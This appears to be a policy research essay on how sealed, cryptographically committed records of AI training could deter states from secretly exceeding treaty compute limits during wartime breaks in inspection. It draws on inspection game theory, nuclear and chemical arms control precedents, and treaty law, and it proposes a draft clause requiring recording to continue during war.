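Designers can choose ε by deciding how much to check. In Aumann and Lindell's protocol, one party sends ℓ scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens all but one of them. Each input bit is also split into m random shares, which gives

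ε = (1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 2^(1−m))

Three copies and three shares give a deterrence factor of 0.5, and ten of each give about 0.9. Inspectors could similarly raise p by sampling more records. But the cryptographic check happens while the protocol is running, so it has no equivalent of q, the chance that the inspectors never arrive.

Aumann and Lindell also distinguish protocols that let a caught cheater keep what it learned from stricter ones in which it learns nothing. They compare the weaker version to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. Cheating in a war is usually like the weaker version, because a state that wins a battle with a forbidden model keeps the victory even if it is caught later. If being caught also cancelled the gain, the penalty in the example would need to be only about 1.9 times the gain.

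### Inspection games

Game theorists began to model inspections in the 1960s to study arms control, according to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995). *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a version in which the inspector has fewer visits than there are periods. A visit reveals only a violation in the same period, and the inspected party keeps the rewards of earlier violations.

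In a model with two periods, an inspector can visit once, the other side can cheat once, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating successfully. If the inspector always came in the first period, the other side would cheat in the second. The inspector's best plan is to come in the first period with probability one third and otherwise in the second. Even then, the other side can expect to gain a third of the value of cheating successfully.

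The inspector does better by announcing such a random plan and committing to it. Von Stengel shows that the other side then acts legally as long as any visits remain. Once the visits run out, it cheats whenever cheating brings a reward.

Without sealed records, an 18-month break in inspections would be like the end of this game, when the inspector has no visits left but many periods remain. With them, a single visit after the war could cover every month of the break. Binding rules for choosing the samples, fixed before the break, would serve as the inspector's announced plan. Deterrence would still depend on the prover believing that the visit will take place.

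### When detection comes too late

Some violations must be detected quickly for detection to be useful. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) calls the longest acceptable delay the "critical time" and looks for inspection strategies that deter violations within that time.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) estimates how short this time might be for AI. In its scenario, two powers agree to pause frontier development when one is six months behind. If the follower cheats from the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch the leader. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7, because its stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

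The two sides then play a game with these payoffs:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each |
| One cheats and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 for the cheater, 0.6 for the other |
| Both race | 1.0 each |

If the victim discovers the cheating before the follower catches up, it resumes development and both sides race. If the probability of detection is x, the cheater's expected payoff is 1.0x + 3.2(1 − x), which is no better than the 2.5 from an honest pause once x reaches 32 per cent. Deterrence can therefore work with quite poor monitoring, as long as detection is timely. Late discovery does not reduce the cheater's payoff, because Gan assumes that the cheater has already won by then.

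Suppose such a pause began on the day the inspectors in the running example left. A follower that started cheating within about the first eight months would catch up before they returned in month 18. If it started later, there would be time to respond only if the inspectors found the violation almost at once. Delayed verification would therefore deter cheating least at the beginning of the break, when a cheater has the most time.

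These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan acknowledges that the values behind the payoffs are not based on evidence, and in the game, overtaking a paused rival is decisive. In the same scenario, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, in month 39.6. A leader in that position could still punish the cheater.

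If a lead proved decisive, it would shrink L as well as q, because a state whose AI gave it a lasting military or economic advantage could ignore sanctions. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that a state expecting such an advantage would have no incentive to accept monitoring.

A dangerous model could also cause harm before the war ends. If developers lost control of one in month 10, a penalty in year four would not undo the damage. The cheater runs this risk too, which lowers its expected gain, but perhaps not by enough to deter it. Gan's payoffs already include this risk, with a lone cheater doubling the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 20 per cent, and cheating without a timely response still has a higher payoff than pausing.

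### Leaders who will not pay the penalty

The people who decide to cheat may be out of office when the penalty arrives. Suppose a leader has a 20 per cent chance of losing power each year and does not care what happens to the country afterwards. The effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the penalty after four years has to be 8.3 times the gain to deter cheating. A government that expects to lose the war may discount the future even more. If defeat would mean exile or prison anyway, a further penalty for breaking an AI treaty would do little to deter it.

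Evidence on delayed punishment comes mostly from research on crime. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed this research in 2013 and found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. If this applied to states, doubling L would not make up for halving q, even though the two changes cancel out in the inequality.

The effect of delay is less clear. In 2001, Nagin and Greg Pogarsky asked students about a hypothetical chance to drink and drive. Likely or severe punishments discouraged them, but the timing of the punishment made no clear difference. Hawaii's HOPE programme promptly jailed people on probation for a few days whenever they failed a drug test. Participants in the first trial used fewer drugs and committed fewer crimes, but a later trial in four other states found no overall reduction in arrests.

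Students and people on probation are poor stand-ins for governments. Police and courts can punish them at little risk, whereas only other states can punish a state, and they may suffer for it. Governments also have advisers who can spend months working out the odds. The research is a reason to doubt that a severe but unlikely penalty would deter cheating, but we can't use it to estimate δ for a war cabinet.

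### After detection, what?

Even certain detection deters cheating only if someone acts on it. The American strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that a potential violator must fear consequences that outweigh the gains from cheating. He discussed how to respond to a detected violation in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains that Iklé distinguished two military responses to a violation. The victim can restore the balance that would have existed without the treaty, or go further and punish the violator. Iklé thought restoration a weak deterrent, since the violator wins if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does. He summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the example, a penalty equal to the gain G amounts to an expected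 penalty of only 0.3 G, so the violator still expects to gain by cheating.

In Gan's game, the response to cheating only restores the earlier situation, but it still deters because the cheater loses the benefits of a peaceful pause. A war may already have destroyed those benefits. In that case, the response would have to threaten what the state hopes to gain from peace, such as trade, the release of frozen assets or the return of territory.

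Iklé wrote that to punish a violator, the victim must be willing to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. A country that has just finished a war may not want to do either. Iklé expected sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and he had little faith in world opinion because "memory is so short".

Forty years later, Roberts found that states had built many institutions for handling violations, and that an American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to an agreement in 1994. But countries were slow to help when a violation did not threaten them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's weapons. After a war between two AI powers, much of the world might likewise prefer to resume trade with both.

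Sealed records could at least reduce arguments about the evidence. Roberts describes how many American allies came to distrust Washington's accusations, for example after it failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Neutral experts could check a record against its signed hash themselves. Cryptographers have extended the covert-adversary model so that whoever catches a cheater gets a certificate that convinces outsiders. Two conflicting registries for the same day, both signed by the prover, would serve as such a certificate. But governments that find punishment inconvenient could still dispute what the evidence means.

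### Reasons a state might not risk it

The case for deterrence is strongest when the war is short or nobody wins it. The Korean War ended in an armistice and the Iran–Iraq War in a ceasefire, and in both, neither side could dictate terms. Nuclear-armed states have particular reason to stop before either is defeated. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, which Perry World House mentions, lasted only days. Some exchanges of information can survive a conflict. In 1992, India and Pakistan began exchanging lists of their nuclear installations every January, and they continued after their 1999 war in Kargil, though neither inspects the other's sites.

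If q is 0.9 and the delay is 18 months, the penalty has to be only about 1.4 times the gain. The gain may also be modest. The prover in the running example can lawfully train models with just under 10^26 operations, so cheating gains it only what a larger model would add to the war effort beyond what those models contribute. A model that takes a month to train and several more to deploy might arrive too late for a short conflict.

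Accomplices add to the risk. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors should routinely question the staff of AI companies and data centres, and delay gives these people more time to talk. In the earlier example, each of 200 people had a 1 per cent chance of talking. If that chance built up evenly over four years, the chance that at least one had talked would be 39 per cent after the first year and 87 per cent after the fourth. A longer delay might therefore raise p even as it reduces the weight of the penalty. Engineers may also refuse to sign false entries that could incriminate them after a change of government.

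Making sanctions relief depend on clean records would avoid part of Iklé's problem. Enemies usually impose sanctions on each other during a war, so nobody would have to organise a new punishment afterwards. The existing sanctions would stay in place until the records passed inspection. Relief would need to be worth several times the gain from cheating, and the prover would have to believe that honesty would earn it. The prover can also make sanctions relief a condition for releasing its records, as Iran did with its sealed recordings.

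The prospect of later inspection seems most likely to deter cheating when two evenly matched states expect a limited conflict and want to trade again afterwards. It seems least likely to deter a state that is fighting for survival or believes a single model could win the war, even though a treaty would be most valuable in those cases.

### Records that expose weaknesses

A state has to accept the recorders before they can deter it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states usually refuse effective monitoring because it would also help their enemies. In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. A deal deters secret arming if

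δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × W − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches the work if it fails. S is the value the deal creates, W is how much better off the cheater is with the new weapon than being punished, k is the cost of the work, and δ now applies to a single period. The left side is what the cheater expects to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. With λ = 0.1, δ = 0.9, S = 2, W = 5 and k = 0.05, the deal fails without monitoring, because the left side is 0.18 and the right side is 0.40. The deal holds once τ reaches about 14 per cent.

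Inspectors who check for cheating also see where a base is weak. The more they see, the more the monitoring state gains by attacking or rearming instead of keeping the deal. If deterring cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible. If monitoring revealed only cheating, some level of it would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

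Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods of rivalry that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s because it feared that the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on limits without them. The two countries could agree to limit large warships, which spies could count from outside.

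Narrow measurements reduce the problem. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes this case but finds no comparable method for AI systems that experts would accept as conclusive.

AI data centres are a difficult case by Coe and Vaynman's standards. The same chips can serve hospitals, train models and plan air strikes, so the records needed to rule out a forbidden run may be stored alongside military secrets. Daley applies their argument to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, and warns that better technology may not help, because AI that is better at spotting violations in the records will also be better at inferring other secrets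 from them.

Sealing the records until after the war removes some of the danger, because the location of a data centre is less useful to an enemy once the bombing has stopped. But the two states may fight again, and the verifier could learn from the logs how fast the prover can bring in new chips or repair damaged ones. The verifier will also have better AI to study the records by the time they are opened. A prover that expects this may refuse to seal its most informative records, which lowers p, or may reject the treaty.

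In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can expel the monitors before it cheats, but its rival notices the expulsion at once and can respond. In a war the monitors leave anyway, so their departure is no longer a sign that the state plans to cheat.

### Would the records reassure anyone during the break?

Later inspection could also reassure a rival that a state has not cheated, which can matter just as much as deterrence if the rival is preparing for the worst. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) puts avoiding worst-case planning first among the lessons of nuclear verification, and Shih and colleagues describe verification as a way to give countries more confidence that others are keeping their commitments. After a war, an honest state could use clean records to argue against a new arms race, or to answer an accusation like the ones Iraq could not disprove.

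During the break, the rival sees only that hashes keep arriving, and a cheater can send them too. Suppose the rival starts with a 50 per cent suspicion that the prover is cheating, and expects an uninterrupted series of hashes from 90 per cent of honest provers and 80 per cent of cheaters. An uninterrupted series then lowers the rival's suspicion only to 47 per cent. If inspectors later open the records, and 90 per cent of honest provers but only 10 per cent of cheaters pass, a pass lowers suspicion from 50 to 10 per cent.

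Whether lower suspicion changes the rival's behaviour depends on what it wants. With Gan's payoffs, it would do better to race whether or not the prover is honest, so no amount of reassurance would hold it back. Only the fear of being caught could do that. But suppose the rival thinks that even a successful race would be dangerous, so that racing alone is worth 2.2 instead of 3.2. It would now rather join a mutual pause than break one. If x is its estimate of the chance that the prover is cheating, it holds back when

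2.5(1 − x) + 0.6x > 2.2(1 − x) + 1.0x

which means when x is below 43 per cent. The hashes alone would not get a rival there from 50 per cent, though they might tip one that started at 45. A successful inspection would do so easily, but only after the break.

The rival might also infer that the prover has probably kept to the limit because cheating would be too risky. That inference is only as reliable as the deterrent, and both governments would be guessing the values of q and L.

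Checking some of the sealed records during the break in inspections would give the rival firmer evidence. A neutral state could check a few random records each month and report only whether they passed, or the prover could publish zero-knowledge proofs of steps chosen by a random beacon. Either would help confirm the declared work, but the rival could still doubt whether the prover had bypassed recorders or used undeclared sites. Each check would also expose the prover to some of the risk that sealing the records was meant to avoid.

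The reassurance may therefore be stronger in a later crisis than in the first. If inspectors had found a state's records sound after one break in inspections, its rival would have a reason to trust the hashes that arrived during the next.

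## What would a treaty have to require?

Sealed records deter cheating only if a state expects inspectors to return and expects to be penalized for records it cannot produce. Both expectations depend on rules that the two sides accept before inspections stop, because they are unlikely to negotiate new ones during a war. The treaty has to specify what each state declares at the start, which records it keeps, when it hands over cryptographic commitments to them, what conditions allow inspectors to return, and what happens if records are missing.

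### A baseline declaration

Inspectors cannot tell whether any chips are missing unless they know how many a state had at the start. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, sets this kind of baseline for chemical weapons. Under its declaration clause, the OPCW's *Article III*, a state must declare every facility for making chemical weapons that it has owned, or that has stood on territory it controls, at any time since 1 January 1946. Under the verification rules in the OPCW's *A. Declarations*, both supplier and recipient must also declare past transfers of the weapons, so inspectors can compare the two accounts. States must submit all this within 30 days after the convention takes effect for them, according to *Information About the Convention*, a guide from NACWC, India's authority for the convention.

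An AI treaty could copy most of these terms. Each state would list its data centres, its chip purchases and sales, and the serial numbers of its chips. The list should include computing power that its companies own or rent abroad, since Germany did much of its forbidden work in other countries in the 1920s. It should also cover past training runs, with a hash of each finished model. Otherwise, a state could train a model during the break and claim it was older than the treaty. A starting date of 2020 would be early enough, because no publicly known model had used 10^24 operations by then.

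The baseline also has to stay current. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged full databases within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force and updated them every six months. They reported most changes within five days, and every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifier. When Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the United States therefore had a database less than six months old. An AI treaty should aim for updates at least that frequent, because states buy chips much faster than they build missiles.

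### Declaring what inspectors may not see

A state would probably refuse to give a likely enemy a list of its military data centres. Nuclear arms controllers have the same problem with warheads. Pavel Podvig and Joseph Rodgers proposed a way around it in *Deferred Verification* (2017), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. They designed it for a treaty that would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. States had discussed such a treaty for decades without starting negotiations.

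Each state would divide its nuclear complex into two segments:

| | Closed segment | Open segment |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Warheads, their components and other classified material | Civilian material, waste, and every plant able to make plutonium or enriched uranium |
| Declared amount | Exact | A best estimate, which the state may correct |
| Inspections | None until material leaves | From the start, including searches for undeclared material |
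| New material | Forbidden | Allowed, under inspection |

The scheme then works as follows:

1. The state declares how much material it has in total and how much of that is in the closed segment.
2. Inspectors compare production records, stocks and waste in the open segment, which could take decades in a large programme.
3. When the state dismantles a warhead, it turns the material into an unclassified form, and inspectors measure it as it leaves the closed segment.
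4. Once the closed segment is empty, inspectors enter its sites and check that the removals add up to the declared amount.

Podvig and Rodgers argue that a state can declare the exact amount of plutonium in the closed segment because it probably knows the amount in each warhead to the gram. It would not have to reveal where its warheads are, how many it has or how they work. It could even add other material to the closed segment to disguise what its weapons contain. The United States has already published a combined figure of 67.7 tonnes for the plutonium in its active weapons and at its dismantling plant, and nobody can calculate the average amount per active weapon from that figure.

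Canada, like South Africa, is a precedent for the inspectors' work in the open segment. It separated about 17 kilograms of plutonium between 1949 and 1954, and later made about 250 kilograms in spent fuel for the United States. It gave the IAEA more than 300,000 pages of records, and in 2005 the agency concluded that Canada had no undeclared nuclear material.

Honest declarations will contain mistakes. The United States first announced that it had produced 994 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, then corrected the figure to 1,045. At 25 kilograms per weapon, the difference is enough for about 2,000 weapons. Podvig and Rodgers would let states correct such figures for the open segment without penalty. They also suggest an amnesty for a state that admits and fully explains a deliberately false declaration, perhaps one made by a previous government. In an AI treaty, an amnesty might persuade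 a new government to disclose a forbidden training run by its predecessor.

### The closed-segment hedge

Suppose a state holds 65 tonnes of plutonium in its closed segment but declares 60. For 30 years, inspectors measure the material as it leaves, and every measurement fits the declaration. Five tonnes are left at the end, enough for 1,250 warheads at 4 kilograms each. Glaser and Patton call this the "closed-segment hedge" in *Deferred Verification* (2018). The hidden stock matters little while everyone has large arsenals, but could give its owner a decisive advantage once the others have disarmed. The state might also move the stock elsewhere just before the final inspection, or send it to an ally.

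Podvig and Rodgers expect the accounts of the open segment to expose any large gap, since the state would have to falsify decades of production records to match its declaration. That check is weak for the biggest arsenals. The United States' own plutonium accounts have a discrepancy of 2.4 tonnes, enough for about 600 warheads, without any known deception.

Glaser and Patton propose further safeguards. States could put material waiting to leave the closed segment into monitored zones, where cameras, 40-tonne concrete blocks at the doors or tethered balloons overhead would show whether anyone removed it. Once only about a tonne remained in a few closed sites, inspectors could control their perimeters, as they did at Votkinsk. Inspectors could also use nuclear archaeology, which Glaser and Patton expect to confirm North Korea's plutonium production to within 3 kilograms.

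An AI treaty could use part of this design. Each state would declare exactly how many chips are in its secret data centres, but not where the centres are. It could not add more chips to them, and inspectors would check the serial numbers when chips were removed. AI chips usually become obsolete within several years, so the check would come much sooner than it does for warheads.

But Podvig and Rodgers keep all production out of the closed segment, and a data centre can produce new models every day. Under the running example's assumptions, 5,300 chips would pass 10^26 operations in an 18-month break, and about 1,600 would in five years. A state's secret data centres would therefore have to together hold fewer chips than that, or keep the same sealed records as its other sites.

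### What to keep, and for how long

Nuclear inspectors already rely on states' legal duty to keep records. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model for its safeguards agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons. Under these agreements, states must keep accounting and operating records for at least five years and report changes in their stocks within 30 days of the end of each month.

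Neither period would suit an AI treaty. The retention period is too short, because a state could lawfully destroy its earliest records before the end of a war as long as the Iran–Iraq War, which lasted nearly eight years. Monthly reports are too slow, because they would give a state time to complete a 29-day run and several weeks to invent an explanation. A state should have to keep its records until inspectors have examined them and declared the period closed, and it should file commitments every day. The schedule below would suit the techniques available.

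| Record | When to file the commitment | How long to keep the record |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, sites and existing models | Within 30 days of entry into force, then after each change | As long as the treaty lasts |
| Registry of what each rack did in each hour | Daily | Until inspectors close the period |
| Data, code and settings of a declared run | Before the run starts, with additions as they arise | Until inspectors close the period |
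| Checkpoints, including the optimizer's averages | Daily | Until inspectors close the period |
| Random samples of network traffic | Within seconds where links allow | Until inspectors close the period |
| Compilers, drivers and a few racks of each chip model | Before first use in a declared run | Until inspectors no longer need to repeat runs |

The treaty should specify file formats and the layout of the registry, and name the one log in which a commitment counts. It could require delivery by courier at least once a week if the cables fail. A week is too short to finish a forbidden run on the example's cluster and then rewrite its records. These duties should begin when the treaty enters into force, well before any crisis, so that both sides learn how often honest sites have faults and gaps.

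### What would reopen access?

Iran promised to release its sealed recordings after a political deal that was never reached. A peace treaty would also be a poor condition for release, since the Korean War ended in an armistice in 1953 and still has no peace treaty. A ceasefire is easier to reach, but a state with something to hide could break it to keep inspectors away. Neither side can delay a calendar date, but it may fall during the fighting.

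A treaty could combine these triggers and open the least sensitive records first. The periods in this table are only illustrative.

| Trigger | What opens | Who opens it |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the last inspection, even if the war continues | A random sample of registry labels, such as "training" or "off" | Neutral inspectors, who report only whether the sample passed |
| 30 days after a ceasefire | The whole registry, code and settings | The custodians, with both sides present |
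| 90 days after a ceasefire | Selected checkpoints, at a sealed site | The prover, with its own key |
| 180 days after a ceasefire | Data centres and recorders | Inspectors from the verifier or a neutral body |

The early stages need no site visits, so a state could not refuse them by arguing that inspectors would find targets for air raids. Inspectors should choose most samples at random, and the verifier should have a limited number of challenges for periods it finds suspicious. The prover could still refuse to use its key, so the treaty should treat a refusal after the deadline like a missing record.

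### When records are missing

If a treaty excused every loss of records blamed on war, it would encourage cheaters to burn their archives. But treating every missing record as a violation would punish honest states for being bombed, and would give an enemy a reason to bomb an archive and then accuse its owner of cheating.

Suppose an honest state has a 30 per cent chance of losing any one archive, while a cheater always destroys the incriminating records. The comparison of the rules below uses the same assumptions about delay and the chance of an inspection as the first deterrence calculation.

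| Rule | Chance that a cheater is punished | Chance that an honest state is punished | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse any loss blamed on the war | 10% | 0% | 30 |
| Treat any missing record as a violation | 95% | 30% | 4.7 |
| Require three copies, and find a violation only if all are missing | 95% | 3% | 3.3 |

The last rule looks best because it makes the state responsible for how many copies it keeps and where, which it can control. The 3 per cent figure assumes that the archives face independent risks, which is unlikely if all three are in the same war zone, so at least one copy should be in a neutral country. Keeping a copy there is easy for the registry and the checkpoints but not for complete network traffic.

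Existing treaties handle gaps in two ways. The CWC is lenient about transfers made between 1946 and 1970. A state that lacks full information about them declares whatever it still has and explains why the rest is missing. The IAEA's model agreement is stricter. The agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council if inspectors are "not able to verify" that no nuclear material went into weapons, even without proof that any did. The board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The board reported North Korea on this basis in April 1993, after the country had refused access to the two suspected waste sites.

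An AI treaty could adopt the IAEA's standard, so that inspectors would not have to either treat missing records as a violation or excuse them. Inspectors would first look for substitute evidence, such as power bills, invoices and wreckage. If too much chip time remained unexplained, they would report that they could not verify compliance. Existing sanctions would then stay in place and inspections would become more intrusive, but the state would not face the penalties for proven cheating.

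The treaty should state how much computation may go unaccounted for. At full speed, the example's cluster could perform 4.7 × 10^27 operations during the break. A hidden run could extend one of the declared runs of 3 × 10^25 operations, so 7 × 10^25 more would reach the limit of 10^26. That is 1.5 per cent of the total, or about eight days of the cluster's time. If the chips could train with faster 8-bit arithmetic, the allowance would have to be about half as large.

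States should also report a loss when it happens. The IAEA's agreement requires special reports without delay if nuclear material may have gone missing. If a state reported within days that a fire had destroyed an archive, neutral observers could look for damage in satellite images. The state's account would be less credible if it first mentioned the fire two years later, when inspectors asked for the files.

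The treaty could also protect archives. The 1954 Hague Convention lets states register refuges for cultural property, which an enemy must then normally spare, provided they are far enough from military targets. A similar register would suit a vault holding a few dozen hard drives, since its location would reveal little of military value. A state that bombed a registered vault should lose the right to object that the records in it are missing.

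### What happens to treaties when war begins?

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which governs most questions about treaties, does not settle how war affects them. Caflisch's *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* recounts that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took up the question in 2004. In 2011 the Commission finished 18 articles, which are not binding but are the most thorough statement of the law.

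According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011), war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty. If the treaty has a clause about war, that clause applies. Otherwise, lawyers interpret the rest of the text, then consider the treaty's subject and the scale and length of the war. An annex lists twelve kinds of treaty that are likely to continue, including those on boundaries, human rights and the conduct of war. Although the list is only indicative, a state that wanted to stop recording could point out that it omits arms control.

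The International Law Commission also says that a state defending itself may suspend a treaty to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with its defence, but an aggressor may not suspend one for its own benefit. Both sides would claim to be the victim, and the Commission leaves the decision mainly to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto it. However, the right to suspend does not override rules that states designed to apply during a war, such as the Geneva Conventions. This is a strong reason for the treaty to state that the duty to keep records is such a rule.

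The Vienna Convention has rules for several other arguments a state might use to stop recording, and drafters can prepare for each.

| Argument | Rule | What the treaty could add |
|---|---|---|
| War has changed everything | Generally, only a change that the parties did not foresee can end a treaty | A statement that the parties foresee war between them |
| The archive no longer exists | Permanent destruction of something indispensable can end a treaty, but not if it results from the state's own breach | A duty to keep several copies in separate places |
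| The other side broke the treaty first | A serious breach lets the other side suspend or end the treaty, unless the treaty has its own rule | A rule that recording continues after a breach |
| The two states have broken off relations | The treaty continues unless it cannot work without diplomatic relations | Delivery of commitments through a neutral state |

It matters whether the war suspends the treaty or ends it. While a treaty is suspended, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* forbids acts that would obstruct its resumption, which would probably include erasing the records. After the war, the Commission's articles let a single state call for a suspended treaty to resume, but reviving a treaty that has ended requires both states to agree.

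### A clause written for war

Some treaties already restrict withdrawal during a war. A state that renounces the 1949 Geneva Conventions while it is fighting stays bound until peace is made. Withdrawal from the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel mines takes six months, but a state that is in an armed conflict when the six months end stays bound until the conflict is over. New START, by contrast, allowed withdrawal on three months' notice.

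Recent events have tested the mine ban's rule. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025, while they were at peace, and left within months. Ukraine could not withdraw because it was at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention. The text does not provide for suspension, and several other parties objected. A wartime clause should therefore cover suspension, and also withdrawal shortly before a war. It might read:

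1. The duties to record, commit, retain and report apply at all times, including during armed conflict between the parties.
2. The parties foresee such a conflict and will not treat it as a fundamental change of circumstances.
3. A party acting in self-defence may suspend the limit on training by notifying the neutral depositary. It may not suspend the duties in paragraph 1.
4. If an armed conflict begins before a party's withdrawal takes effect, or within a year afterwards, the duties in paragraph 1 continue until inspectors have examined that party's records.
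5. The duties in paragraph 1 are separable from the rest of this treaty and survive its suspension or termination.

The third paragraph is the most debatable. Without it, a government that believed it needed a larger model to survive would have to break the treaty, and would then have a strong reason to falsify its records too. The paragraph would let that government train the model openly and keep an honest record, so both sides would know after the war what had been trained. But a forbidden model may be most dangerous in wartime, and the rival would probably suspend the limit too as soon as it learned of the notice. States that mainly want a reliable account of the war might accept the paragraph, but those that fear losing control of advanced AI would want to leave it out.

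A treaty cannot force a government at war to keep recording, but a clear clause requiring it would make it much harder for the government to claim that erasing records was a lawful response to the war. That might help neutral states agree on sanctions.

### Law and diplomacy in December 2026

AI developers must already keep some records, though for domestic regulators rather than foreign inspectors. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, companies that offer general-purpose models must document how they trained them, including the number of operations and the training time, and give the documents to the EU's AI Office on request. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to keep each version of this documentation for ten years after the model's release. The act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, which are the systems a rival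 would worry about most.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They may redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep detailed records of their safety tests while a model was in use and for five years afterward. The governor signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

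Federal policy relies on voluntary promises, including AI companies' commitments under a White House accord to hire outside auditors. Auditors with access to training logs could become useful witnesses after a war, but a rival state would hardly trust auditors the companies had hired.

Talks between the United States and China have not reached limits on training. Their official AI dialogue came out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that worries about access and verification could disrupt it. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of serious AI incidents, and he presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). In November, Brookings' *What is next for the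 US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) described both the dialogue and the channel as moving forward.

Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. The November 2026 paper by Shih and colleagues examines how governments could turn broad goals for AI into verifiable claims. It groups the methods by whether they rely on oversight, proofs or infrastructure, and discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust. It is meant to support dialogue, not to serve as a draft agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is for a coalition led by the United States and China, but it depends on continuing access to chips and sites.

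None of these laws, commitments or proposals appears to require a state to seal records of its AI development so that a rival can inspect them after a break. The EU's rules come closest in content because they cover compute and training methods, but they let a company revise its documents and don't require it to deposit a cryptographic commitment abroad. Adding one would take little effort. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that let states close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. Two governments could begin before agreeing on any limit, by having their companies deposit a daily hash of existing training records with a neutral state.
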